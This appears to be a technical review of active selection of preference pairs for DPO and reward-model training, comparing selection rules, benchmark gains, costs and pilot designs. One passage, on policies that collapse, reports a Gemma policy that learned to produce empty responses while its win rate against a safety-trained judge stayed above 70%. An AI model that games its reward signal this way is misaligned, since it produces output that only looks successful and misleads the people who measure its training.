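*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of ensemble with three other ways of estimating uncertainty. None of the four was best on every dataset and model size. Ensembles with a frozen language model did much better when that model was already a reward model. ActiveUltraFeedback starts from such a model, the four-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The loop therefore begins with a model that already predicts people's preferences well. In a specialist field that the Skywork data barely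 cover, the loop would probably need more labels to become useful.

The bounds in *RewardUQ* rarely excluded the true preference rate, but very wide bounds would rarely exclude it either. A more useful check is to split a few hundred held-out labeled pairs into high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty halves and compare the ensemble's error rates. If the ensemble isn't wrong more often on the high-uncertainty half, its uncertainty estimates won't help a team choose pairs.

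### One prompt through the rules

Suppose a prompt has four responses and k is 1.

| Response | Mean | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

A and B are probably good and D is probably bad. C could be nearly as good as A or the worst of the four. For each pair, the bounds give this range for the chance that the first response wins:

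| Pair | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35.4% | 76.9% | 41 points |
| A and C | 40.1% | 98.8% | 59 points |
| A and D | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10 points |
| B and C | 31.0% | 98.5% | 68 points |
| B and D | 83.2% | 97.8% | 15 points |
| C and D | 16.8% | 97.3% | 81 points |

**InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest range, C and D. It ignores quality, so neither response needs to be any good.

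**MaxMinLCB** estimates the lowest plausible chance each response has of beating each rival. It picks the response whose worst figure is highest, and pairs it with the rival that gives that figure. A's worst figure is 35.4%, against B. B's is 23.1%, against A, and those for C and D are below 2%. The rule therefore pairs A with B.

**Double Thompson Sampling** draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and picks the response with the highest score. It then redraws all the scores until a different response comes out highest, and pairs the two. In a single round, A scores highest 76% of the time, B 22% and C 2%. The final pair is A and B about 93% of the time.

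One of the new rules, **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling** (DRTS), picks the first response in the same way, then makes new draws and picks the response with the lowest draw. D has the lowest draw 75% of the time and C 25%. DRTS pairs A with D 57% of the time, A with C 19%, and B with D 17%.

**DeltaUCB**, the other new rule, picks the pair with the highest possible chance of a win. Here that pair is A and C, at 98.8%, because C might be terrible. If the judge finds that C is good, the label corrects a large error in the ensemble and brings C's upper and lower bounds closer together.

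The remaining rules don't use the ensemble. Random selection picks each of the six pairs with equal probability. The original UltraFeedback rule has a judge score four responses and pairs the best with one of the other three at random. The best-and-worst rule has the judge score the whole pool and pairs the best response with the worst, which here would be A and D if the judge's scores matched the ensemble's means. The last rule always chooses Qwen3 32B's response and rejects Qwen3 0.6B's, as in delta learning.

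### What a budget buys under each rule

All the rules that use the ensemble need labels for only two responses per prompt. With a pool of thirty and a budget of 20,000 scored responses, the rules yield:

| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, InfoMax, MaxMinLCB, both kinds of Thompson sampling, DeltaUCB | 2 | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 5,000 |
| Best and worst | 30 | 666 |
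| Fixed Qwen pair | 0 | no limit |

The difference is larger if people compare responses instead of scoring them. Labeling a single pair then takes one comparison, while finding the best and worst of thirty responses takes 43, so 20,000 comparisons yield 20,000 pairs with the first method and 465 with the second.

### What the trained models gained

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from all the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B on it. The table shows the change on four benchmarks after DPO, where 0.01 is one percentage point. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For the last column, they separately trained a reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

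| Rule | Mean of the four | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.506 | 0.083 | 0.468 | 0.713 | 0.758 | 0.290 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.077 | +0.056 | +0.028 | +0.024 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | +0.036 | +0.072 | +0.039 | −0.001 | +0.037 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst | +0.111 | +0.289 | +0.150 | −0.016 | +0.022 | +0.318 |
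| Fixed Qwen pair | +0.137 | +0.316 | +0.130 | +0.047 | +0.055 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.011 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.037 | +0.013 | +0.034 | +0.011 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.027 | +0.006 | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.259 | +0.143 | +0.050 | +0.055 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.281 | +0.137 | +0.025 | +0.040 | +0.339 |

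With the same number of labels, the two new rules gained more than two and a half times as much as random pairs. They did slightly better than the best-and-worst rule, which needs fifteen times as many scores. On three other prompt collections, the new rules gained 0.088 to 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random pairs. The best-and-worst rule did better than both new rules on those collections.

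DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule beat DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or any of the three older active rules.

Reward models benefited less. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection, and random pairs were already nearly as good as DRTS. A reward model has to rank many kinds of responses, so variety in the data probably matters more than a wide quality gap within each pair. The results for the fixed Qwen pair support this. It was the best rule for DPO but by far the worst for reward models, probably because a model can tell the two Qwen models' responses apart by style without learning much about quality in general.

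### Finding the best response is a different problem

Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options of unknown value. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one won. ActiveUltraFeedback treats each prompt's thirty responses as the options. The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner, which *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) defines as the option that beats every other in a direct comparison.

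Algorithms for this problem are designed to minimize regret, which is the total, over all comparisons, of how much worse the compared options were than the winner. Low regret matters for a search engine that compares two rankings by showing both to its users, because every poor ranking annoys somebody. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) proves that its method's regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles it. The method does this by comparing strong options with each other. It also drops options whose confidence bounds show that they are unlikely to win, as *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2018) explains.

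In a preference dataset, a poor response annoys nobody and makes a good rejected response. The judge's average scores for the selected pairs show what each rule does to the quality gap:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Mean gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.016 |
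| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 |
| Best and worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 |

As designed, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong responses, and their chosen responses are among the best in the table. But their rejected responses are almost as good, which leaves DPO little to learn from. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality is hard to predict, so even its chosen responses are weak.

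The gain levels off once the gap passes about 1.6 points, well above the 0.55 points that Geng and colleagues found on the same scale of 1 to 5. The two figures measure different things. Geng and colleagues averaged the difference between two models, so prompts on which the weaker model did better cancelled out some of the others. In a random pair, the judge always puts the higher score first, so even two equally good models with variable scores would show a gap.

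Changing the candidate pool affected the gain as much as changing the rule did. With only the fifteen largest models in the pool, DRTS gained 0.017, about as little as the bandit rules, because it had few weak responses to reject. It gained 0.073 with only the fifteen smallest, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.112 with all thirty.

The best rule for choosing pairs depends on what the labels are for. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used labels to train a reward model that picks the best of 100 responses from a small Gemini model. Fine distinctions among good responses matter for this task, and Double Thompson Sampling performed best. It matched the performance of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth as many labels. InfoMax did very well early on but then fell far behind, perhaps because it kept using labels on responses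 already known to be poor.

### When uncertain pairs do help

InfoMax's poor result in ActiveUltraFeedback seems to conflict with work at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also label the most uncertain pair, and with fewer than 20,000 labels they matched a standard pipeline trained on 200,000. Their policy, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, generates sixteen responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 heads predicts the chance that one response beats another, and the judge labels the pair on which these predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have wasted a label.

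The results differ partly because the two systems use the labelled pair differently. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the same pair trains the reward model and later the policy, so a pair of two weak responses is a bad example for DPO even if the ensemble learns a lot from it. Asghari and colleagues use labels to train the reward model, which then provides the training signal for the policy. The policy trains mostly on other pairs, made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so the gap in score between the two responses is still wide.

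The two systems also calculate uncertainty differently. Suppose three heads score response A at 1, 2 and 3, and response D at 0, 1 and 2. Every head puts A one point ahead, so they agree completely. Asghari and colleagues measure the variance across heads of the predicted chance that A wins, which is zero here. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common alternative, the variance of the difference between the two scores, which is also zero. But InfoMax bounds each response's score separately, putting A between 1 and 3 and D between 0 and 2. The chance that A wins then seems to lie anywhere from 27% to 95%, so InfoMax could use a label on a comparison where the heads already agree. A team that wants to label uncertain comparisons should calculate the difference within each head before measuring uncertainty.

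Pair selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues updated their policy after every 64 prompts and collected new responses from it, while the standard pipeline collected all its responses from the starting model. Even with randomly chosen pairs, their system did much better than that pipeline. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends the curves far beyond the data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for human judges in training and in the final evaluation.

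### With other training algorithms

Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SimPO. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the starting model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table shows the mean gain on the four benchmarks when training on all the pairs.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
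| UltraFeedback rule | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| Best and worst | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

When training used IPO or SimPO, DRTS still ranked first or tied for first, but its lead over random pairs shrank. With SimPO the lead was 0.015, equal to the standard deviation between repeated runs. The new selection rules still reached their best scores with far fewer pairs, while random selection needed a large dataset to catch up. Active selection is therefore most useful to a team that can afford only a few thousand labels.

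Changing the algorithm also made more difference than changing the rule for choosing pairs. SimPO on random pairs gained 0.166, more than DPO on any dataset in the table, but most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, SimPO on random pairs gained an average of 0.057, less than the 0.083 that DPO gained with DRTS.

Choosing pairs with InfoMax and training with IPO cut the model's GSM8K score from 0.758 to 0.001. A team that changes its selection rule should therefore train on a small sample first.

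### How solid the gains are

AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA account for 79% of DRTS's total gain after DPO and 87% of DeltaUCB's. Across GSM8K and IFEval, the average gain was 0.053 for DRTS and 0.026 for random pairs. DeltaUCB's was 0.033, too close to random to count as better. A team that mainly wants better mathematics or instruction-following should expect much smaller gains than the headline figures.

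The headline figures are also somewhat high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101. They had tried up to twelve combinations of settings for each active rule and chosen among them using the same benchmarks they report. If all twelve were equally good, picking the best would add about 0.01 by luck, enough to explain most of the drop for DRTS and about half of it for DeltaUCB. Even the lower figures are more than double the gain from random pairs. On RewardBench 2, however, the repeated runs averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as random pairs at 0.278. Those runs may have used settings chosen for DPO, but they leave little evidence that active selection improves reward models.

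For plain DPO on common tasks, the fixed Qwen pair did best and needed no labels. Paying for active selection is easier to justify when a team also needs a reward model, uses another training algorithm, or works in a field where the larger Qwen model isn't reliably better.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. None of the nine rules simply takes the responses that the original Skywork model scores highest and lowest, with no ensemble and no retraining, so the gains could come largely from Skywork's 26 million pairs. The judge's labels do seem to matter, since early experiments that replaced them with scores from a larger Skywork model produced much worse policies. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which the next section covers, gives another reason to doubt active selection.

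Active selection needs fewer labels but more compute for generation. Generating thirty responses to every UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 GPU hours, scoring them all took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. Melikidze and colleagues scored everything in advance so that they could test many selection rules on the same responses. In real use, the judge would score only two responses per prompt, which would cut scoring to 40 hours and the total to about 670. Random selection would need only about 80 hours for the same prompts because it can choose its two models before they generate any responses.

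By the same estimate, 10,000 actively selected pairs take about 110 GPU hours, which is more than 60,000 random pairs take. If the judge is a model the team runs itself, active selection produces a better policy but saves no computing time. If people are the judges, 50,000 fewer labels save $15,000 at AlpacaFarm's 30 cents a label, far more than the extra GPU time should cost. The pool of the five largest and five smallest models needs a third as many responses but keeps 72% of the full pool's parameters, so it probably cuts computing time by less than two thirds.

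No person labelled the pairs in these experiments. A model judge gives consistent scores to two responses that have nothing in common, but people may not. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that comparisons between entirely dissimilar items can draw unreliable answers, as can comparisons between near-identical ones. The new rules select many dissimilar pairs, such as a detailed answer from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and a confused one from a model with half a billion. Most will be easy to judge, but some will pair a correct answer to the wrong question with a poor answer to the right one.

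People also take longer to label pairs than a model does. At 64 prompts a round, 10,000 pairs take 156 rounds, and each round can't start until the previous one is labeled. A team with human annotators would need larger batches, perhaps a day's work at a time, so the ensemble would choose pairs based on less recent labels than in these experiments.

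## Choosing pairs by the trained model's own uncertainty, and the case for random choice

An ensemble adds another model to train and check. With DPO, the ensemble is optional because the policy already gives every response y an implicit reward, s(y). Several selection rules use this reward, or its gradient, to choose which pairs to label next. The rules choose different pairs, and a 2026 comparison found that one of the earliest does no better than random choice.

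### Pairs with the widest implicit-reward gap

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, collect labels in rounds. In each round, the policy writes two responses to each of a few thousand random prompts, the rule picks 128 of these pairs, and a judge labels them. The policy then returns to its starting weights and trains on all the labels so far. The rule picks the pairs with the highest

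|s(y₁) − s(y₂)|

A wide gap means the policy strongly favours one response. If the judge prefers the other, DPO gives the pair a weight near 1, so the label corrects a confident mistake.

A two-stage version first filters the prompts by entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from N = 8 sampled responses:

entropy ≈ −(1/N) × (log P(y₁) + … + log P(y_N))

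In their summarisation task, this version draws 8,192 prompts, keeps the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and labels the 128 pairs with the widest gaps. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so prompts that call for long responses tend to have high entropy even when the entropy per token is low.

They tested both versions on two small models. GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, completed film reviews in a positive tone, and Pythia, with 805 million, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model for reviews and against a human-written summary for Reddit posts, averaged over nine runs.

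| Task | Labels | Random | Widest gap | Entropy, then widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

On reviews, 512 labels on pairs chosen by the two-stage version did as well as 768 on randomly chosen pairs. That saves a third of the labels, or about $77 at AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per label. The gap between implicit rewards can't help choose pairs in the first round, when every implicit reward is still zero.

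The argument about confident mistakes is weaker than these results. Suppose a pair has a gap of g, and the policy favours the same response as the judge with probability q. The pair's average weight at the start of training is

(1 − q) × sigmoid(g) + q × sigmoid(−g)

If the policy is right half the time, the average weight is 0.5 whatever the gap. At a gap of 2, the average weight is 0.40 if the policy is right 63% of the time, and 0.21 if it is right 88% of the time, the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for that gap. Wide gaps therefore get a higher average weight only if the policy is wrong more often than right. Choosing wide gaps may have worked simply because it avoids wasting labels on nearly identical responses, which always have a small gap.

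Wide gaps also make the judge's errors more harmful. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, compared with only about 60% for GPT-3.5, so they paid to use GPT-4 as the judge.

### Pairs with the smallest gap

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that a team should label the pairs with the smallest |s(y₁) − s(y₂)|. When this gap is small, the policy gives each response about a 50% chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses the same estimate to measure uncertainty, where values near 0 or 1 mean that the policy is confident.

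Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and then trained it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The resulting model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. The rule picked one pair per prompt, and PairRM, a small reward model, labelled it. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the smallest-gap pairs gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then the widest-gap pairs.

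The order was the same when they took one random pair per prompt and used the gap to choose which prompts to label. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps to the other 15,000 made the policy clearly worse, so those labels would not have been worth buying even at a very low price.

Yang and colleagues think the two papers disagree because Muldrew and colleagues started with a policy not yet trained on the judge's preferences and collected only a few hundred labels. At that stage, the policy's confident predictions are often wrong. After 10,000 pairs they are more often right, and the policy learns little from labels that confirm them. If so, a team could start with wide gaps and switch to small ones later, but neither paper tested this.

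Choosing pairs with small gaps has a drawback when people do the labeling. Near-duplicate responses also have small gaps, and annotators would find many of them impossible to rank. Yang and colleagues assume that every pair takes equal effort to label, and PairRM does use the same compute for any pair. A team that uses this rule with human annotators should first remove near-duplicates, for example with the embedding similarity that AEPO uses.

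### Spending more in the early rounds

Yang and colleagues also ran three rounds of labelling, with the latest policy writing the responses each time. Policies trained on smallest-gap pairs improved in every round, while those trained on random pairs improved a little in the first one or two rounds and then got worse. The researchers then compared three ways to divide 30,000 prompts among the rounds, using the smallest-gap rule each time. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges.

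| Prompts in each round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 in each | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

They recommend spending more at the start, because a policy that improves early writes better responses to compare in later rounds. The evidence for this is thin. The two judges disagree on whether front-loading beats an even split, and the benchmark has only about 800 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly one point. There is slightly better evidence against saving most of the budget until last. Front-loading costs nothing extra, so a team with 3,000 labels could reasonably use 1,500, 1,000 and 500 over three rounds.

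### Pairs that teach something new

How much a label changes the policy depends on more than its weight in the loss. It also depends on how the two responses differ and on whether earlier pairs already covered that difference. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, build both into their rule. They assume that only the last layer of the policy changes in training, so a fixed list of features describes each response. If x is the difference between the two lists and p is the policy's estimate of the chance that the first response wins, the rule picks the pair with the highest

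β² × p × (1 − p) × xᵀH⁻¹x

The matrix H adds up the information from the pairs already chosen. With one feature and no earlier pairs, the score is proportional to x² × p × (1 − p), the information a label gives about that feature's worth. The inverse of H lowers the score of a pair whose comparison the dataset already covers.

Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the policy's predictions shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. This guarantee is of little use for small budgets, because with 4,096 features, as in Mistral 7B, d/√n doesn't fall to 1 until n reaches about 17 million. The rule could still rank pairs usefully with far fewer labels.

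*ActiveDPO* drops the assumption about the last layer. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the gradient of the implicit reward, a list showing how much a small change in each of the policy's parameters would raise or lower it. They subtract one response's gradient from the other's to get g, and pick the pair with the highest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over all the pairs chosen so far.

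For example, suppose g has only two entries and a length of 1, and V starts as the identity matrix, so every pair scores 1. Once the team has labelled a pair whose g points along the first axis, another in the same direction scores 0.71, while one at right angles still scores 1. After nine labelled pairs in that first direction, a tenth scores 0.32. The rule therefore spreads the labels over different kinds of comparison. It has no p × (1 − p) term, so a pair can score highly even when the policy can already predict the label.

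A full gradient has billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train in place of the full network. They then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Results were worse with fewer numbers and no better with more. They also scale every gradient to the same length so that the number of tokens in a response has less influence on the choice.

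The justification for the rule is a proof that the error in the predicted reward gap is at most a constant times the pair's score, plus a small remainder. The proof assumes that:

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with bounded rewards;
- the reward comes from a fully connected network, which is so wide that its gradients barely change during training;
- the rule uses the full gradients, without compression or rescaling.

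Language models are transformers, not fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one step, treating the trained network as a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model), is unproven for transformers. The theory is a reason to try the rule but doesn't guarantee it will work.

They tested it with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions that need long answers. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the 3,000 pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences labelled the pairs and scored the final policies on 100 prompts. ActiveDPO's policies generally earned the highest average reward, though in one test the other methods had caught up by the last round. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but worse than random on Llama 2, where it started strongly and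 then fell behind. This would fit with wide gaps helping only while the policy's predictions are poor.

In another experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different data, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the first copy its worst win rate gave the second copy its best. Pairs selected for one policy may therefore work poorly if a team later changes its base model. Random selection doesn't depend on the policy's predictions, although the responses may still come from the old model.

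### The comparison with random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, from April 2026, tests the two-stage version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule on newer models (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B). The researchers used 10,000 examples in each of three settings: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions from UltraFeedback. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses in its dataset, then trained it with DPO on new pairs of its own responses, which they picked either at random or with the rule.

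The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small older reward model, to three sizes of GPT-5, and included Beaver, which was trained for safety, and Skywork-Reward-V2. The same judge that labelled the pairs also measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point. Each result is an average of three runs.

Random choice had a higher win rate than selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of policy, setting and judge, and selection had the higher rate in the other 10. In six of those ten, at least some of the random runs had badly damaged the policy. In the other four, selection led by 0.3 to 2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

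The paper concludes that selection brings little or no benefit. Its results with GPT-5 judges are worse for selection than that, as random choice won all six comparisons:

| Policy | Setting | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5 nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
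| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting policy, so the selected labels produced no gain in two of the UltraFeedback rows. Selection did leave accuracy on standard benchmarks 0.2 to 1.1 points higher in the three harmlessness rows.

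Selection was also slow, taking 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The researchers treat this as a strong argument against selection, but it matters less if people do the labelling. If each cycle covers 64 pairs, 10,000 pairs take nearly eight hours of GPU time instead of 23 minutes. At a few dollars an hour, the difference costs about as much as 100 human labels. The better argument against selection is that it did not improve results.

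### Policies that collapse

The main exception in *Random Is Hard to Beat* is Gemma 2B in the harmlessness setting. With Beaver as the judge, random choice lowered the policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.55 points, while selection raised it by 0.06. With DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by 12.35 points under random choice and by 0.39 under selection. The researchers suggest that selection reduces the risk of collapse in fragile policies.

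The evidence for this comes from only a few runs. The spread of the Beaver results fits one random run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed, so one collapse in three runs would account for the difference. Selection didn't prevent collapse elsewhere. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost an average of 9.4 points with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. Of all 27 combinations, six had an average loss of more than nine points with random choice, and three did with selection.

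These collapses often did not show in the win rate. In the DeBERTa runs where Gemma lost more than 12 points of accuracy with random choice, its average win rate was 79%. Llama 3.2 3B lost 11.5 points in the same setting and had a win rate of 74%. When asked what naphthalene does, one collapsed Llama policy replied that an election had not been rigged.

The researchers examined in more detail one Gemma run with Beaver as the judge. Responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 59 after 200 training steps. By step 500, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, so the run would have looked successful from the win rate alone. Beaver presumably scored an empty response as safer than an ordinary one.

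### Why selection helped in some studies

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests one rule on policies of up to seven billion parameters, drawing all the candidates for a prompt from a single policy. It is strong evidence against that rule, especially since Yang and colleagues also found that pairs with wide implicit-reward gaps did worse than random pairs. It doesn't test choosing pairs by small gaps or by gradients, and it doesn't report results at a few hundred labels, where Muldrew and colleagues found their gains.

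It also appears to conflict with the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose rules likewise select pairs with wide gaps and produced more than twice the gain of random pairs. One difference is that their candidate pool mixed responses from strong and weak models. Responses from a single policy are usually closer in quality, so any selection rule has smaller differences to work with.

The two rules also measure different quantities. Melikidze and colleagues predict quality with a reward model trained on millions of pairs. The implicit reward predicts quality much less accurately. In Yang and colleagues' pools of eight, the policy agreed with the judge on only 63% of the widest-gap pairs. If quality and implicit reward are both normally distributed, this implies a correlation of about 0.16. The two responses in a widest-gap pair would then be only about 4% further apart in quality, on average,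 than two random responses. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be twice as far apart as two random responses.

A rule that selects for wide implicit-reward gaps in one policy's responses may therefore choose pairs that are close to random in quality, while favouring unusual prompts and responses. But a varied pool alone isn't enough, since InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty, did worse than random choice with the same pool.

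Before collecting new labels, a team can check whether its rule measures quality by applying it to a few hundred pairs it has already labelled and counting how often the judge chose the response the rule scored higher. If that happens in about 60% of pairs, the rule is unlikely to find wide quality gaps. Rules meant to find small gaps or new directions can't be checked this way and need a trial.

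### A pilot before paying for selection

The trial splits a small budget between random and selected pairs. With 1,500 labels, which cost $450 at AlpacaFarm's rate, it could work like this:

1. Draw three separate random sets of 250 pairs, and run the selection rule three times with different random seeds to get three more sets of 250. Use at least two rounds, because a rule based on implicit rewards may have nothing to go on in the first.
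2. In every round, mix the random and selected pairs before sending them to the annotators.
3. Train one policy on each set, with the same starting model, settings and number of steps.
4. Compare the policies' win rates using a judge that didn't label the pairs, and check each policy's accuracy on a few benchmarks.

The sets have to be separate, because training three times on the same 250 pairs shows how much the results vary from chance in training, but not how much they vary with the choice of pairs.

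A comparison with three runs per method can detect only a large difference. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the median standard deviation between runs was 2.7 points. The difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2.7 × √(2/3), or 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per method, that threshold falls to 2.4 points. A pilot with three runs per method would probably detect Muldrew and colleagues' six-point lead on reviews but might miss their four-point lead on summaries.

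A team can first run a larger pilot with a model as the judge. At AlpacaFarm's price of $12 per thousand labels, ten runs of 250 pairs for each method cost $60. If the rule does clearly worse than random choice, the team can drop it without paying for human labels. If it does better, the team still needs the smaller human pilot, because people may find the selected pairs harder to judge than a model does.

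If the pilot shows no clear difference, random choice is the better default. It needs no scoring code, and its pairs are a fair sample of the pool, so the team can use them to measure how often annotators disagree or prefer the longer response. The 750 random labels from the pilot can go straight into the final dataset.

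## Cutting a labelled dataset down

A team can choose to train on only some of the pairs it has labelled. In some pairs the wrong response is marked as preferred, and others are too hard for the model to learn from or repeat a comparison that already appears many times in the dataset. Dropping such pairs saves training time and may produce a better policy, but it doesn't recover the money spent on labels.

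Filtering a dataset that people have already labelled saves little compared with the cost of the labels, so the main reason to do it is to train a better policy. Human labels for the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback would cost about $18,300 at AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents each. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) needed about 36 GPU-hours to train an eight-billion-parameter model on those pairs for two epochs. Training on a tenth of them would save about 32 GPU-hours, or roughly $100.

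Wrong labels seem common enough to make that possible. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. Some of those disagreements are the reward model's mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, it will disagree with 22% of labels even when only 10% are wrong.

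### Keeping the clearest pairs

Deng and colleagues' method, BeeS, keeps the pairs whose labels look most certain:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.
2. Use it to calculate each pair's implicit gap, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, leaving out β.
3. Calculate the external gap, which is the same difference in the scores of a public reward model.
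4. Turn each gap into a rough probability that the label is right, combine the two, and keep the pairs with the highest result.

The formulas for the last step are

p = (gap + 2) / (U + 2), limited to between 0 and 1

combined = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

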